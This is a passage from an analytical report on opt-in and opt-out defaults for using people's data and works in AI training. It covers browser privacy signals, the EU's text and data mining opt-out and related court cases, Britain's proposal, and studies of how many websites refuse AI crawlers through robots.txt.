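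That setting makes any consent rate for the prompt harder to interpret. People who have turned off all requests never see the prompt, so a rate among those who saw it leaves out some of the firmest refusals. A rate among everyone who uses the app includes them and will be lower. Two companies can therefore publish very different figures for the same behaviour.

Apple also has a commercial interest, because it sells its own advertising. Its prompt shifts control over the question from the app developer to Apple.

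### Signals from the browser

Even a fair banner takes time to answer, and people see dozens of them. Farronato and colleagues estimate that letting people decide once, in the browser, would benefit them much more than improving the banners on each site. Engineers have tried to create such a browser setting several times.

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was an early attempt to let browsers compare a website's privacy practices with the user's wishes. Websites were supposed to describe their practices in a code that browsers could read. Microsoft built P3P into its browsers, but most websites never adopted it. Nouwens and colleagues explain that it was too complicated for ordinary site owners and that no regulator pushed for it.

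Do Not Track was a much simpler system in which the browser added a short message to every page request, asking the site not to track the user. But websites had no general legal duty to comply, so the signal worked only if they chose to honour it. In 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. Advertising groups replied that a signal users had not chosen did not express those users' wishes, and that member companies did not have to honour it. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015, but by then few companies honoured the signal even from users who had turned it on themselves.

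The advertisers were right that a default signal does not show whether someone objects to tracking or has never thought about it. But the same objection seems to apply to treating silence as consent, which websites also did. Years later, about a third of the British sites that Nouwens and colleagues examined still counted scrolling, visiting or something similar as consent.

Lawenda draws the more practical lesson that such a signal works only if its recipients accept it as the user's choice. AI companies could object, as advertisers did, that a refusal set by a platform is not the user's choice. A law specifying which signals count would largely settle such disputes.

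### Global Privacy Control and California's browser law

Global Privacy Control is a newer signal that works much like Do Not Track but has legal force in some American states. Companies could ignore Do Not Track, but regulators treat Global Privacy Control as a binding refusal, according to Direct Message News' *Global Privacy Control improved on Do Not Track* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining opt-out signal*, describes such signals as automatic messages telling every business they reach not to sell or share personal information or use it for targeted advertising. California and Colorado both have rules about these signals.

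The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) requires a business to treat an opt-out signal as a valid request from the browser or device that sent it, without demanding extra information first. If the person previously changed a setting on the site to allow the sale of their data, the signal overrides that setting, though the business may point out the conflict. The signal's provider must make clear that it is meant to opt people out of sale and sharing, which makes it harder for businesses to argue, as they did about Do Not Track, that the signal means nothing.

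California also fines companies that ignore refusals. The car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million and the clothing company Filson $218,000, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California Opt-Out Fines*.

People can only send a privacy signal if their browser offers one. In 2025 California passed the Opt Me Out Act, which requires browsers to do so, and The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicts that it will help people across the country. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cookie Gate's *GPC Signal Handling*. California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, is still working on detailed rules for the signals and opened a formal public comment period on them on 4 December 2026 (CalPrivacy, 2026).

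The law requires browser makers to provide a setting, but the signal is still off by default. How many people turn it on will probably depend on where browsers put the setting and whether they mention it. Google makes the most popular browser and earns a great deal of money from advertising, so the conflict of interest behind cookie banners could reappear there.

The signal will probably have little effect on AI training. It covers the sale and sharing of personal information, and the proposed rules exempt businesses that do neither. A chatbot company that trains its model on its users' conversations would therefore seem to be exempt, as long as it doesn't pass the data on. The signal might apply if a website sold its users' data to an AI developer.

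The signal also doesn't reach AI crawlers. A browser sends it when its user visits a site, but when a crawler later copies that user's posts from the site, the user's browser isn't involved. A browser setting that covered AI training would need both a broader legal right and a way to attach the refusal to the content itself.

### Five features to look for

Researchers who study dark patterns often sort them into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. *Cookiescanner* (2023) cites a manual review of 300 news sites that found obstruction in 43 percent of consent notices and interface interference in 45 percent. These categories are a little broad for judging a single settings page. The experiments and the overdraft case point to five narrower features, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

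| Feature | What to look for | Evidence that it changes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | The box or switch already permits the use when a person first sees it | Very strong: a large randomised experiment, with a similar gap across 2,000 websites |
| Unequal buttons | The button for agreeing is larger or brighter than the one for refusing | Moderate: randomised experiments, but mostly smaller effects |
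| Extra steps | Refusing takes more screens, clicks or typing than agreeing, as an objection form like Meta's can | Strong: several randomised experiments |
| Repeated asking | The question returns after a no but not after a yes | Suggestive: surveys of bank customers |
| Vague labels | The wording hides what the person is agreeing to, like the overdraft services that banks called "Courtesy Pay" | Suggestive: widespread confusion among bank customers, but no test of the wording alone |

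## The European Union's copyright opt-out and Britain's proposal to copy it

While a cookie banner sets the default for visitors to one website, a law can set it for everyone at once, including people who have never dealt with an AI company and never see a consent prompt. Copyright is normally an opt-in rule, since anyone who wants to copy a protected work needs the owner's permission. AI training involves copying, because a developer has to download a work before analysing it. In 2019 the European Union reversed the default for this kind of copying.

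### What Article 4 allows

Article 4 of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market covers text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Companies as well as researchers may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the rightholder has not expressly reserved the use. The reservation must take an appropriate form, such as machine-readable means for material on the open web. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), a developer who wants to mine a reserved work needs the rightholder's authorisation. A reservation therefore restores the ordinary opt-in rule for that work.

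Universities, libraries and similar institutions have a separate exception for scientific research under Article 3, and rightholders cannot opt out of that one.

Nobody had to tell rightholders that the default had changed, and many of them have probably never heard of Article 4. The rule also covers material that was already online, so a company may mine a blog post from 2009 unless someone has since added a reservation.

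### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Under Article 4 alone, a rightholder would have to sue a developer that ignored its opt-out. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a public regulator. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The policy must include identifying and obeying opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance and has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

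A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out how a provider can comply. Providers who sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and other machine-readable signals that a standards body has adopted or that interested parties have agreed on in a process run by the EU. Most of the largest American and European model developers have signed, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Providers who haven't signed are still bound by Article 53.

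Rightholders can check only to a limited extent whether a developer followed their opt-outs. Each provider must publish a summary of its training data, which names its crawlers and lists the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized providers list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The owner of a small website may therefore find no mention of it even if a crawler copied every page. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about particular domains, but it doesn't require them to.

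### No agreed signal

Article 4 doesn't specify which machine-readable signals count. The Commission held a consultation on this from December 2025 into January 2026. The Commission planned to publish a list of agreed protocols and review it at least every two years, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. The consultation evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a summary by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies.

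A workshop on 2 June 2026 did not produce an agreed standard, and the Commission postponed a second one. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a technology industry blog, argues that none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose and complains that the Commission kept the industry's trade associations out of the workshops. There was still no agreed standard on 19 October 2026, according to *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission by Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known free copyright licences.

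One disagreement is about whether to attach an opt-out to a website or to a file. A line in robots.txt protects a picture on one site only. Some of the other protocols attach the opt-out to the file, which would suit a photographer whose work appears on twenty sites run by other people. According to the industry post, anyone can alter such labels, websites routinely strip them out, and they don't reliably show who owns a picture. These are real weaknesses, but robots.txt alone gives people who don't control a website no way to opt out.

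The Commission has also been studying a central registry of reservations, which would store a digital fingerprint of each work so that developers could recognise a copy wherever they found it. Creative Commons supports an EU registry. A registry could make refusals much more effective, although somebody would still have to register each work. It would also provide a count of refusals, which Article 4 does not.

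Meanwhile, the largest companies may themselves decide how site owners refuse training. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed a proposal for a single robots.txt signal that site owners could use to refuse training by all crawlers, and promised to support it by 2027. Cooper points out that the proposal has no official standing but could become the usual method anyway. That would make refusing simpler for site owners, but the companies that have to obey the refusal would largely have chosen its form.

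### A photograph in Hamburg

The most important European lawsuit about reservations concerns a photograph that Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, had put online through a stock photo agency. LAION, a non-profit association, was building a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to pictures, with descriptions, which developers can use to train image generators.

CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, describes how LAION built its dataset. LAION took the links and descriptions from an American dataset and downloaded the pictures in the second half of 2021. Software then checked whether each picture matched its description and removed the poor matches. The finished dataset contains no pictures, but LAION had to copy them to run the check, and one of the copies was a preview of Kneschke's photograph.

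The agency's terms barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on its site for any purpose. Kneschke argued that this was a valid reservation. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim under the exception for scientific research, so it didn't have to decide whether the reservation was valid. LexisNexis' *First EU ruling* (2024) reports that the court nevertheless indicated that a reservation in ordinary language might be enough. Rightholders could take some hope from this remark, but it was not the basis for the court's decision.

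The Hamburg Higher Regional Court disagreed on 10 December 2025. German law is stricter than the wording of the directive because it recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the court accepted that the clause was broad enough to cover LAION's downloads even though it never mentioned mining. The law firm Garrigues summarises the test for machine-readability as whether automated systems can reliably find, interpret and apply the reservation. The clause failed because Kneschke hadn't shown that software could do this with an English sentence in 2021.

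The test depends on the technology available when the copying happens. Today's language models can read terms of use, so the same sentence might be a valid refusal for a picture that a crawler copies in 2026. This helps people who write their refusals in plain words, but it makes the law hard to use. Kneschke had to prove what crawlers could read several years earlier, which is difficult for one photographer.

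He would have lost even with a valid opt-out, because the appeal court also accepted LAION as a research organisation, and the German research exception does not let rights holders opt out. It did not matter that commercial developers can also use the dataset. But a company that follows LAION's links and downloads the pictures makes its own copies, and under EU law a commercial company would need to rely on Article 4 for them.

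The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether an exception allowed it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION wasn't mining, because it compared one picture with one description at a time instead of analysing a mass of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining.

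The court did not rule that day. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, expected it to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice about machine-readable opt-outs, which would delay a final answer. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for the decision.

### Whose refusal counts

Kneschke relied on an opt-out clause that a photo agency had written. The appeal court rejected the clause because of its form, not because the agency had written it, which suggests that an agency's opt-out can protect a photographer if it takes the right technical form. An agency can presumably also leave its pictures open to crawlers against the photographer's wishes.

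Musicians in Germany delegate consent in a more organised way, through GEMA, a collecting society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers. In May 2022 its members' meeting changed the standard contract so that GEMA could declare reservations on members' behalf. Its 2023 terms for music on the internet also require licensees to declare a reservation, according to a judgment in GEMA's case against OpenAI (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). GEMA needs this because lyrics appear on many sites it doesn't run.

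This arrangement can protect a songwriter who has never heard of Article 4. But it requires an organisation with lawyers and enough bargaining power to impose conditions on its customers, and many bloggers, amateur photographers and illustrators have no such organisation.

### The EU court's first case on generative AI

National judges have had to interpret Article 4 without a ruling on AI training from the Court of Justice. The Court's first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, comes from Hungary. Like Company runs several news sites and accuses Google of using their articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions.

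Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the judges leave the training questions unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports that he gave his view anyway. He thinks Article 4 generally permits training language models, but he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

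According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a refusal, including the separate name Google provides for refusing AI uses. Terms of use could also count if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. This is close to the Hamburg test, but applied to crawlers that are much better at interpreting text.

Google had argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly agree to a chatbot using them in its answers. Szpunar rejected this argument, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). In Szpunar's view, then, a publisher's silence permits training because Article 4 gives it that effect, but it is not general consent. A chatbot may still freely repeat the facts in an article. But it can infringe the publisher's right if it bypasses a paywall or another technical barrier, or if it copies the article's wording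 so closely that readers no longer need the original.

The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have only begun deliberating. If they follow Szpunar's recommendation to skip the training questions, the status of training under Article 4 will remain formally undecided.

### Britain's proposal

Since 2014 British law has allowed people to copy works for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company therefore generally needs permission to copy copyrighted works in Britain to train a commercial model. In December 2024 the government proposed to move closer to the European rule. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government favoured an exception that would let developers train on works they could lawfully access, unless the rightholder had reserved their rights in an effective and accessible machine-readable format.

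The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. The government's progress statement of December 2025 reported that 88 percent of online survey respondents wanted to require licences in all cases, while only 3 percent supported the opt-out the government preferred. People with a strong interest chose to take part, and many of them worked in the creative industries, so these figures don't measure what the British public or the average rightholder wants.

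In March 2026 the British government told Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option. Australia had already gone further in October 2025, when its government ruled out a text and data mining exception for AI training.

### Arguments for an opt-out default

Supporters of an opt-out argue that developers cannot ask every copyright owner for permission. If it cost one euro to find and contact the owner of each picture in LAION's dataset, the search would cost €5.85 billion before anyone received a fee. Many owners would never reply, and others would be impossible to identify.

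The cost of asking permission is a strong argument against negotiating work by work, but a weaker one against licensing in bulk, because a photo agency or a society like GEMA can sign for a whole catalogue at once. The problem is worst for amateur pictures, old forum posts and works whose owners nobody can trace. That may justify an exception for those works, but not obviously for the works of a publisher with a licensing department. The cost of asking also doesn't show that the use should be free. A government could let developers train without permission and charge them a levy, and Creative Commons has proposed one that would pay into a general fund for open information.

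Supporters also say that developers need data on a huge scale. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that countries with restrictive rules lose the chance to build models that understand their own language and culture. Biga sees the EU's opt-out as a compromise that gives developers access without a licence for every item but still lets rightholders withdraw their work. The argument about language and culture seems most convincing for smaller languages, where there is less text and a few large publishers or archives may hold much of the best material. However, an opt-out doesn't solve that problem, because those publishers are among the most likely to know how to opt out.

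Compared with an opt-in rule, an opt-out rule also gives developers free use of works whose owners stay silent but would have refused, asked for money or never answered if asked for permission. Developers gain as much from owners who don't know they have a choice as from those who don't mind, so a large gain in data is not evidence that the rule respects owners' wishes.

Biga adds that copyright still protects creators when a model produces something too close to their work. That helps a novelist whose paragraphs a chatbot reproduces nearly word for word, but does little for an illustrator who objects to the training itself, or who loses commissions to pictures that copy no particular drawing.

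### Arguments against it

The main objection to an opt-out is that it puts the work of refusing on the people least able to do it. A developer can write one program that reads opt-out signals on millions of sites, while each rightholder has to learn that the rule exists, find every site where the work appears, and persuade whoever runs it to add the signal. A large publisher can pay someone to do this, but a part-time illustrator probably can't.

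As defenders can point out, someone who runs a website and knows what to put in robots.txt can opt out in a few minutes. But the agency in the Hamburg case was a business that sold pictures online, and its refusal still failed. German law had required a machine-readable form only since June 2021, just before LAION's downloads, so the agency may not have caught up. A common signal and a good registry would make such mistakes rarer and weaken the objection considerably, because much of the present burden comes from poor tools, but they would not help people who never hear of the rule.

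An opt-in rule wouldn't remove the inequality either. A photo agency could include permission for AI training in its standard contract, and a photographer who needs the agency would have little choice but to sign. Developers could also press people to agree, as American banks did with overdrafts. Large rightholders would probably receive most of the licence fees, and how much reached individual creators would depend on their contracts. A developer may also be able to avoid a national rule by training its model in another country.

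Mistakes are easier to correct under an opt-in rule than under an opt-out. A rightholder who stayed silent by accident under an opt-in rule can give permission later, and the developer can use the work in its next model. A late refusal under an opt-out usually can't undo past training. The exception is a work whose owner nobody can find, because under a strict opt-in rule no one can ever license it. Developers have to leave it out even if its author would have been happy to see it used.

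## robots.txt and the websites that use it to refuse AI crawlers

European law allows several machine-readable ways to refuse AI training, but site owners overwhelmingly use robots.txt. In October 2026 Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. In each country, more than 93 percent of the sites that refused did so mainly through robots.txt. The format was created in 1994 to stop crawlers from overloading servers. In its standard form, it only lets an owner admit or refuse crawlers by name. The owner can't set a price, or allow one use of a page and forbid another.

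### How the file works

The file sits at the same place on every site, so a crawler can read it before fetching anything else. This one refuses two AI crawlers and admits a search engine:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

A "User-agent" is the name a program gives when it requests a page. The first two lines name the crawlers that the next rule applies to. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl. In the third line, the site owner asks both to stay off the whole site. The slash stands for every page, whereas "Disallow: /drawings/" would apply to only one folder. The last two lines allow Googlebot, the crawler for Google's search engine, to visit every page.

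Crawlers may fetch whatever a site's robots.txt file doesn't forbid, so a site without the file is open to every crawler. The default therefore permits any crawler the owner hasn't named, including crawlers that don't exist yet.

A site owner can reverse this default. A rule addressed to an asterisk covers every crawler that has no rule of its own, so a file can refuse all crawlers except those it admits by name. This makes robots.txt an opt-in scheme, but it also shuts out any search engine or web archive the owner forgot to list. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) examined 40,455 sites that had stayed popular for two years and found that fewer than 2 percent refused all crawlers this way.

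### Keeping the list of names current

Most owners who want to refuse AI training therefore have to know what each crawler is called. OpenAI alone uses several names. GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. Refusing only GPTBot still lets the other two visit. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) point out in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that a page may still reach the training data if ChatGPT-User copies it into a conversation and the company trains on conversations.

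A site owner can refuse some of Google's AI uses by naming Google-Extended in robots.txt. Googlebot still fetches the page, because Google-Extended has no crawler of its own, and the rule only asks Google not to use the page for certain models. Refusing Googlebot itself would be drastic. Chowdhury (2026) notes in *terms.txt* that Googlebot serves both search and AI products, and that Google's search engine supplies roughly 88 percent of referral traffic.

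Even researchers have to compile their own list of AI crawler names. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) combined four sources to list 63 crawlers. The most thorough news sites in the study refused 54 of them.

A robots.txt list of AI crawlers soon goes out of date. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025) compares AI crawler traffic in May 2024 and May 2025. GPTBot's share rose from 5 to 30 percent, while that of Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fell from 42 to 7 percent. A new crawler from Meta, the owner of Facebook, accounted for 19 percent. A website owner who refused all the busiest AI crawlers in May 2024 and did not update the file would have allowed Meta's new crawler a year later.

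News publishers pay more attention than most, but they fell behind too. In May 2024, 53 percent of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tracked refused OpenAI's GPTBot, but only 7 percent refused Anthropic's training crawler, ClaudeBot. About 11 percent refused an older Anthropic name, though the two groups may overlap. A year later, the share refusing GPTBot had hardly changed, while the share refusing ClaudeBot had reached 42 percent. Most of the publishers that added ClaudeBot during that year probably already objected to Anthropic in 2024 and just hadn't listed the name.

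Liu and colleagues also found errors, such as a folder name without its opening slash, in about 1 percent of the files they studied. The single robots.txt signal that Google and three other companies have promised to support would remove much of this work, at least for the crawlers of companies that adopt it.

Other signals already exist, but few sites use them. A "noai" tag in the page itself, which doesn't depend on crawler names, appeared on fewer than 0.2 percent of the sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed. *From robots.txt to ai.txt* (Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million domains and found that a newer permission file, ai.txt, is emerging mainly on technology-focused sites. Robots.txt remains dominant, and its rules about AI crawlers mostly refuse them.

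### How many sites refuse

Few sites refused AI crawlers before August 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPTBot would respect robots.txt. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced the change on 14,000 domains whose pages had gone into three widely used training datasets. They counted a domain as restricted if it completely refused at least one of a group of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives. According to Chowdhury's summary, restrictions covered almost none of the datasets' tokens (words or parts of words) in April 2023 and more than 5 percent in April 2024. Among the most actively maintained domains, they covered more than a quarter.

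These early figures may be too low. Liu and colleagues estimate that software used by Longpre's team misread about one robots.txt file in ten, often by overlooking refusals. The team has since corrected the software.

News organisations were among the first to refuse AI crawlers. According to Lawenda, Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that 48 percent of the top news sites in ten countries were refusing OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

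More recent counts cover different parts of the web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of the million sites that Google Chrome users visit most. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared reputable news sites with sites that spread misinformation, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, took a random sample of young software and finance companies backed by the American investor Y Combinator. The lists Lawenda used come closest to covering ordinary websites.

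| Sites | Date | What counts as refusal | Share refusing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,179 reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | At least one of 63 AI crawlers, whole site | 60.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| 493 misinformation sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | At least one of 63 AI crawlers, whole site | 9.1% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| 1,000 most visited sites | Aug–Sept 2025 | GPTBot, whole site | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
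| 1 million most visited sites | Aug–Sept 2025 | GPTBot, whole site | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 569 startup sites | October 2026 | At least one of seven training crawlers, on any of six common pages | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |
| 3.4 million sites in five countries | October 2026 | Any AI crawler, whole site, or another signal against AI training | 0.7% (Germany) to 3.8% (Czech Republic) | Lawenda |

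### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in refusal rates comes from differences in popularity. In all five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a list of the world's most popular were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to refuse as the rest. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31 percent refused, compared with 0.7 percent of all German sites on the list. Platforms and hosting companies also set many of the refusals on ordinary sites. In each country, only 0.23 to 0.44 percent of sites had a refusal in a robots.txt file that was unique to that site, and software had probably generated some of those files too.

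Refusal rates also vary by type of site. Among the million most visited sites, more than 14 percent of entertainment and news sites refused GPTBot, compared with 9 percent of education sites and 4 percent of shopping sites. Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference in refusal rates between reputable news sites and misinformation sites, because outside roughly the 10,000 most popular sites, the two groups differ even at similar popularity. Misinformation sites are somewhat less open than their robots.txt files alone would indicate. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in both groups refused at the server.

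Some of the variation comes from how refusals are counted. The 60 percent figure for reputable news sites includes any site that refuses at least one of 63 crawlers, but only 53 percent refused GPTBot. The rates also exclude sites without a robots.txt file, which raises them a little. Among all working sites in the study, about 58 percent of reputable sites and 7 percent of misinformation sites refused at least one AI crawler.

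Counting partial refusals can make a larger difference. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from a company that sells web-scraping tools, reports that 30 percent of retail sites restrict AI crawlers, far above the 4 percent for shopping sites. But Zyte counts any site where a "Disallow" rule names an AI crawler, so a shop that blocks the crawler only from its checkout pages could be included. The two samples also differ in date and in how sites were classified.

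The refusal rate for news sites depends on which sites are counted as news, even within one study. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34 percent of 3,668 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check refused GPTBot, more than twice the rate for the broader news and politics category in their list of a million sites. About 4 percent of the million sites refused even Googlebot, so part of the 10.6 percent probably comes from owners who want no crawlers at all.

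Counts based on Common Crawl miss some refusals, because sites that refuse its crawler rarely enter its archive. To measure how much this affected his lists, Lawenda also drew a random sample from the register of all Slovak domains. In that sample, 4.3 percent of working sites refused AI training, compared with 2.9 percent on the Slovak list.

Refusal seems to have spread since these studies began, though the pace is uncertain. The share of reputable news sites refusing AI crawlers rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in January 2024, and then more slowly to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. HTTP Archive's *Generative AI*, which covers about 12.9 million sites of all kinds, reports that the share of robots.txt files naming GPTBot rose from 2.6 percent in 2024 to about 4.5 percent in 2025. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* gives 13 percent for September 2026,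 but this doesn't show that the share tripled in a year, because it uses a much smaller sample and appears to count any rule for any AI crawler, including rules that admit one.

Some publishers also use refusal as a bargaining position. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues followed stopped refusing GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others. A large publisher can refuse until an AI company pays, but the owner of a small blog can't expect such an offer. Publishers' higher refusal rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they object more strongly to AI training.

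### What artists wanted and what they did

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, most of whom earn money from it. More than 97 percent said they would like to use a tool for blocking AI crawlers if their website host offered one. The survey gives some indication of what the owners of open sites would prefer, which can't be learned from counting robots.txt files.

Few of the 203 artists were in a position to use robots.txt, and 119 (59 percent) had never heard of it. Most of those who had heard of it understood roughly what it does, but only 38 of them also had a personal website. Twenty-seven of these 38 had not used robots.txt to protect their site, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file. Another five could change the file on their own site but also posted their work on platforms where they could not.

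The researchers then briefly explained robots.txt to the 119 artists who had never heard of it. Afterward, 75 percent of these artists said they were likely or very likely to use it, although 77 percent did not trust AI companies to obey it.

Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 websites listed in the directories of two American artists' associations. Most of the artists used one of eight hosting services, which largely determined what they could do with robots.txt. Only the paid version of Wix, a website builder, let customers edit the file directly. None of the artists who used that version had edited the file, and the researchers found the controls confusing when they tried them.

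Squarespace, another website builder, offered a simple switch that added ten AI crawler names to robots.txt. Of the 293 artists who used Squarespace, 49 (17 percent) had turned it on. Even so, they used it far more often than Squarespace's customers in general. In Lawenda's five countries, only 0.19 percent of live Squarespace sites used the setting in October 2026.

Liu and colleagues contrast the 17 percent with the 75 percent who said they would use robots.txt, but the two figures describe different people. The 75 percent applies only to artists who had just learned about the file, and the explanation they read was close to an advertisement. It called robots.txt "an easy way for artists to protect their work" and a "quick win", although it also warned that some companies ignore it. The artists could also say yes in the survey without having to do anything.

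The survey probably also attracted artists who were already worried about AI. The researchers recruited through artists' professional networks and asked participants to pass the survey on. Nearly six in ten participants used Glaze, a program that alters pictures to make them harder for AI to imitate, and two of the researchers had helped create it. Glaze is probably far less common among artists in general.

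But even if only half of the artists on Squarespace wanted to refuse AI crawlers, and everyone who turned on the switch was among them, about two-thirds of those who wanted to refuse still hadn't done so.

The difference between the two website builders suggests that effort matters, since some artists used a simple switch and none edited the file. But the switch takes only one click, so effort explains little of why other artists didn't use it. Many probably didn't know it was there or didn't understand what it did. Squarespace described the result as "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", without mentioning robots.txt or listing the crawlers the switch covered. The switch couldn't guarantee that result, because crawlers can ignore robots.txt.

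### Sites that want to be found

Artists may be unusual in wanting to refuse AI crawlers. A small business might leave its site open because it hopes that ChatGPT will recommend it. HTTP Archive suggests that popular sites refuse crawlers more often because they can do so without losing visitors. A little-known site may not want to risk losing visitors.

The startup study offers some support for this view. Only three of the 569 sites (0.5 percent) refused an AI search crawler. GPTBot was named in 98 of the files, but only 11 sites refused it, so at least 87 named it while leaving the tested pages open. Some of these lines may have come from a template, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody had thought about AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject because they run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. But they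 set their counting rules before collecting the data and published each site's results without naming it.

However, wanting to appear in AI search is a reason to admit search crawlers, but not necessarily training crawlers. OpenAI and Anthropic use separate names for the two, so a website owner can refuse one and admit the other. Only 15 of the 569 startups did this. The rest may welcome training, because a chatbot that has learned about a company's product can mention it without searching the web. They may also be unaware of the distinction, or worry that refusing any AI crawler will make them harder to find. That worry has some basis for Google, which uses one crawler for both purposes.

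More than four in five of the startups named no AI crawler, which is consistent with any of these explanations. Some owners of the million most visited sites seem to distinguish between uses, since 10.6 percent of the sites refused GPTBot but only 6.5 percent refused ChatGPT-User.

Wanting to be found is a much less convincing explanation for why artists don't refuse AI crawlers. An illustrator gains little when an image generator learns to imitate her style, and the artists in the survey who knew about robots.txt but hadn't used it mostly said they lacked the skill or access. There is little evidence either way for the many small shops, clubs and blogs between these two groups. Lawenda suggests asking site owners on hosted platforms if they know about the setting that determines whether their sites refuse AI crawlers.

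## Shop platforms and networks that refuse AI crawlers for their customers

Some companies that write robots.txt files for their customers refuse AI crawlers unless the customer objects, while others refuse them only if the customer turns on a setting. Comparing the two groups is the closest anyone has come to testing both defaults for AI training. Lawenda made this comparison across the 3,445,751 working websites in the five-country survey.

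### Who wrote the refusal

A refusal in robots.txt looks the same whether the site owner or a platform put it there. But a platform that writes files for thousands of customers uses a template, so Lawenda compared each file with the templates of known platforms and hosting companies. Lawenda used documentation and archived files to determine whether each template refuses by default or only after the customer turns the refusal on. If a refusing site's file matched no template but was identical to another site's, Lawenda classed it as shared, since both owners may have copied the same list or installed the same plugin. Lawenda classed the remaining refusing sites' files as individual.

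As a check, a language model labelled 300 sites without seeing the results. It agreed with Lawenda's classification of whether the site refused AI crawlers for 299 of them. This agreement is weaker evidence about who set each refusal, because identifying that depends on knowing the right templates.

| Service | If the customer does nothing | Share of sites refusing | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | The file refuses AI crawlers | 95.2% | 2,558 Polish shops |
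| Shoptet, a shop platform | The file refuses training and allows search | 60.3% | Its Czech shops |
| Shoptet | Same | 62.4% | Its Slovak shops |
| Shoptet | Same | 67.0% | Its Hungarian shops |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | No refusal | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country | Listed sites that use Cloudflare's network |
| Squarespace | No refusal | 0.19% | Its live sites |

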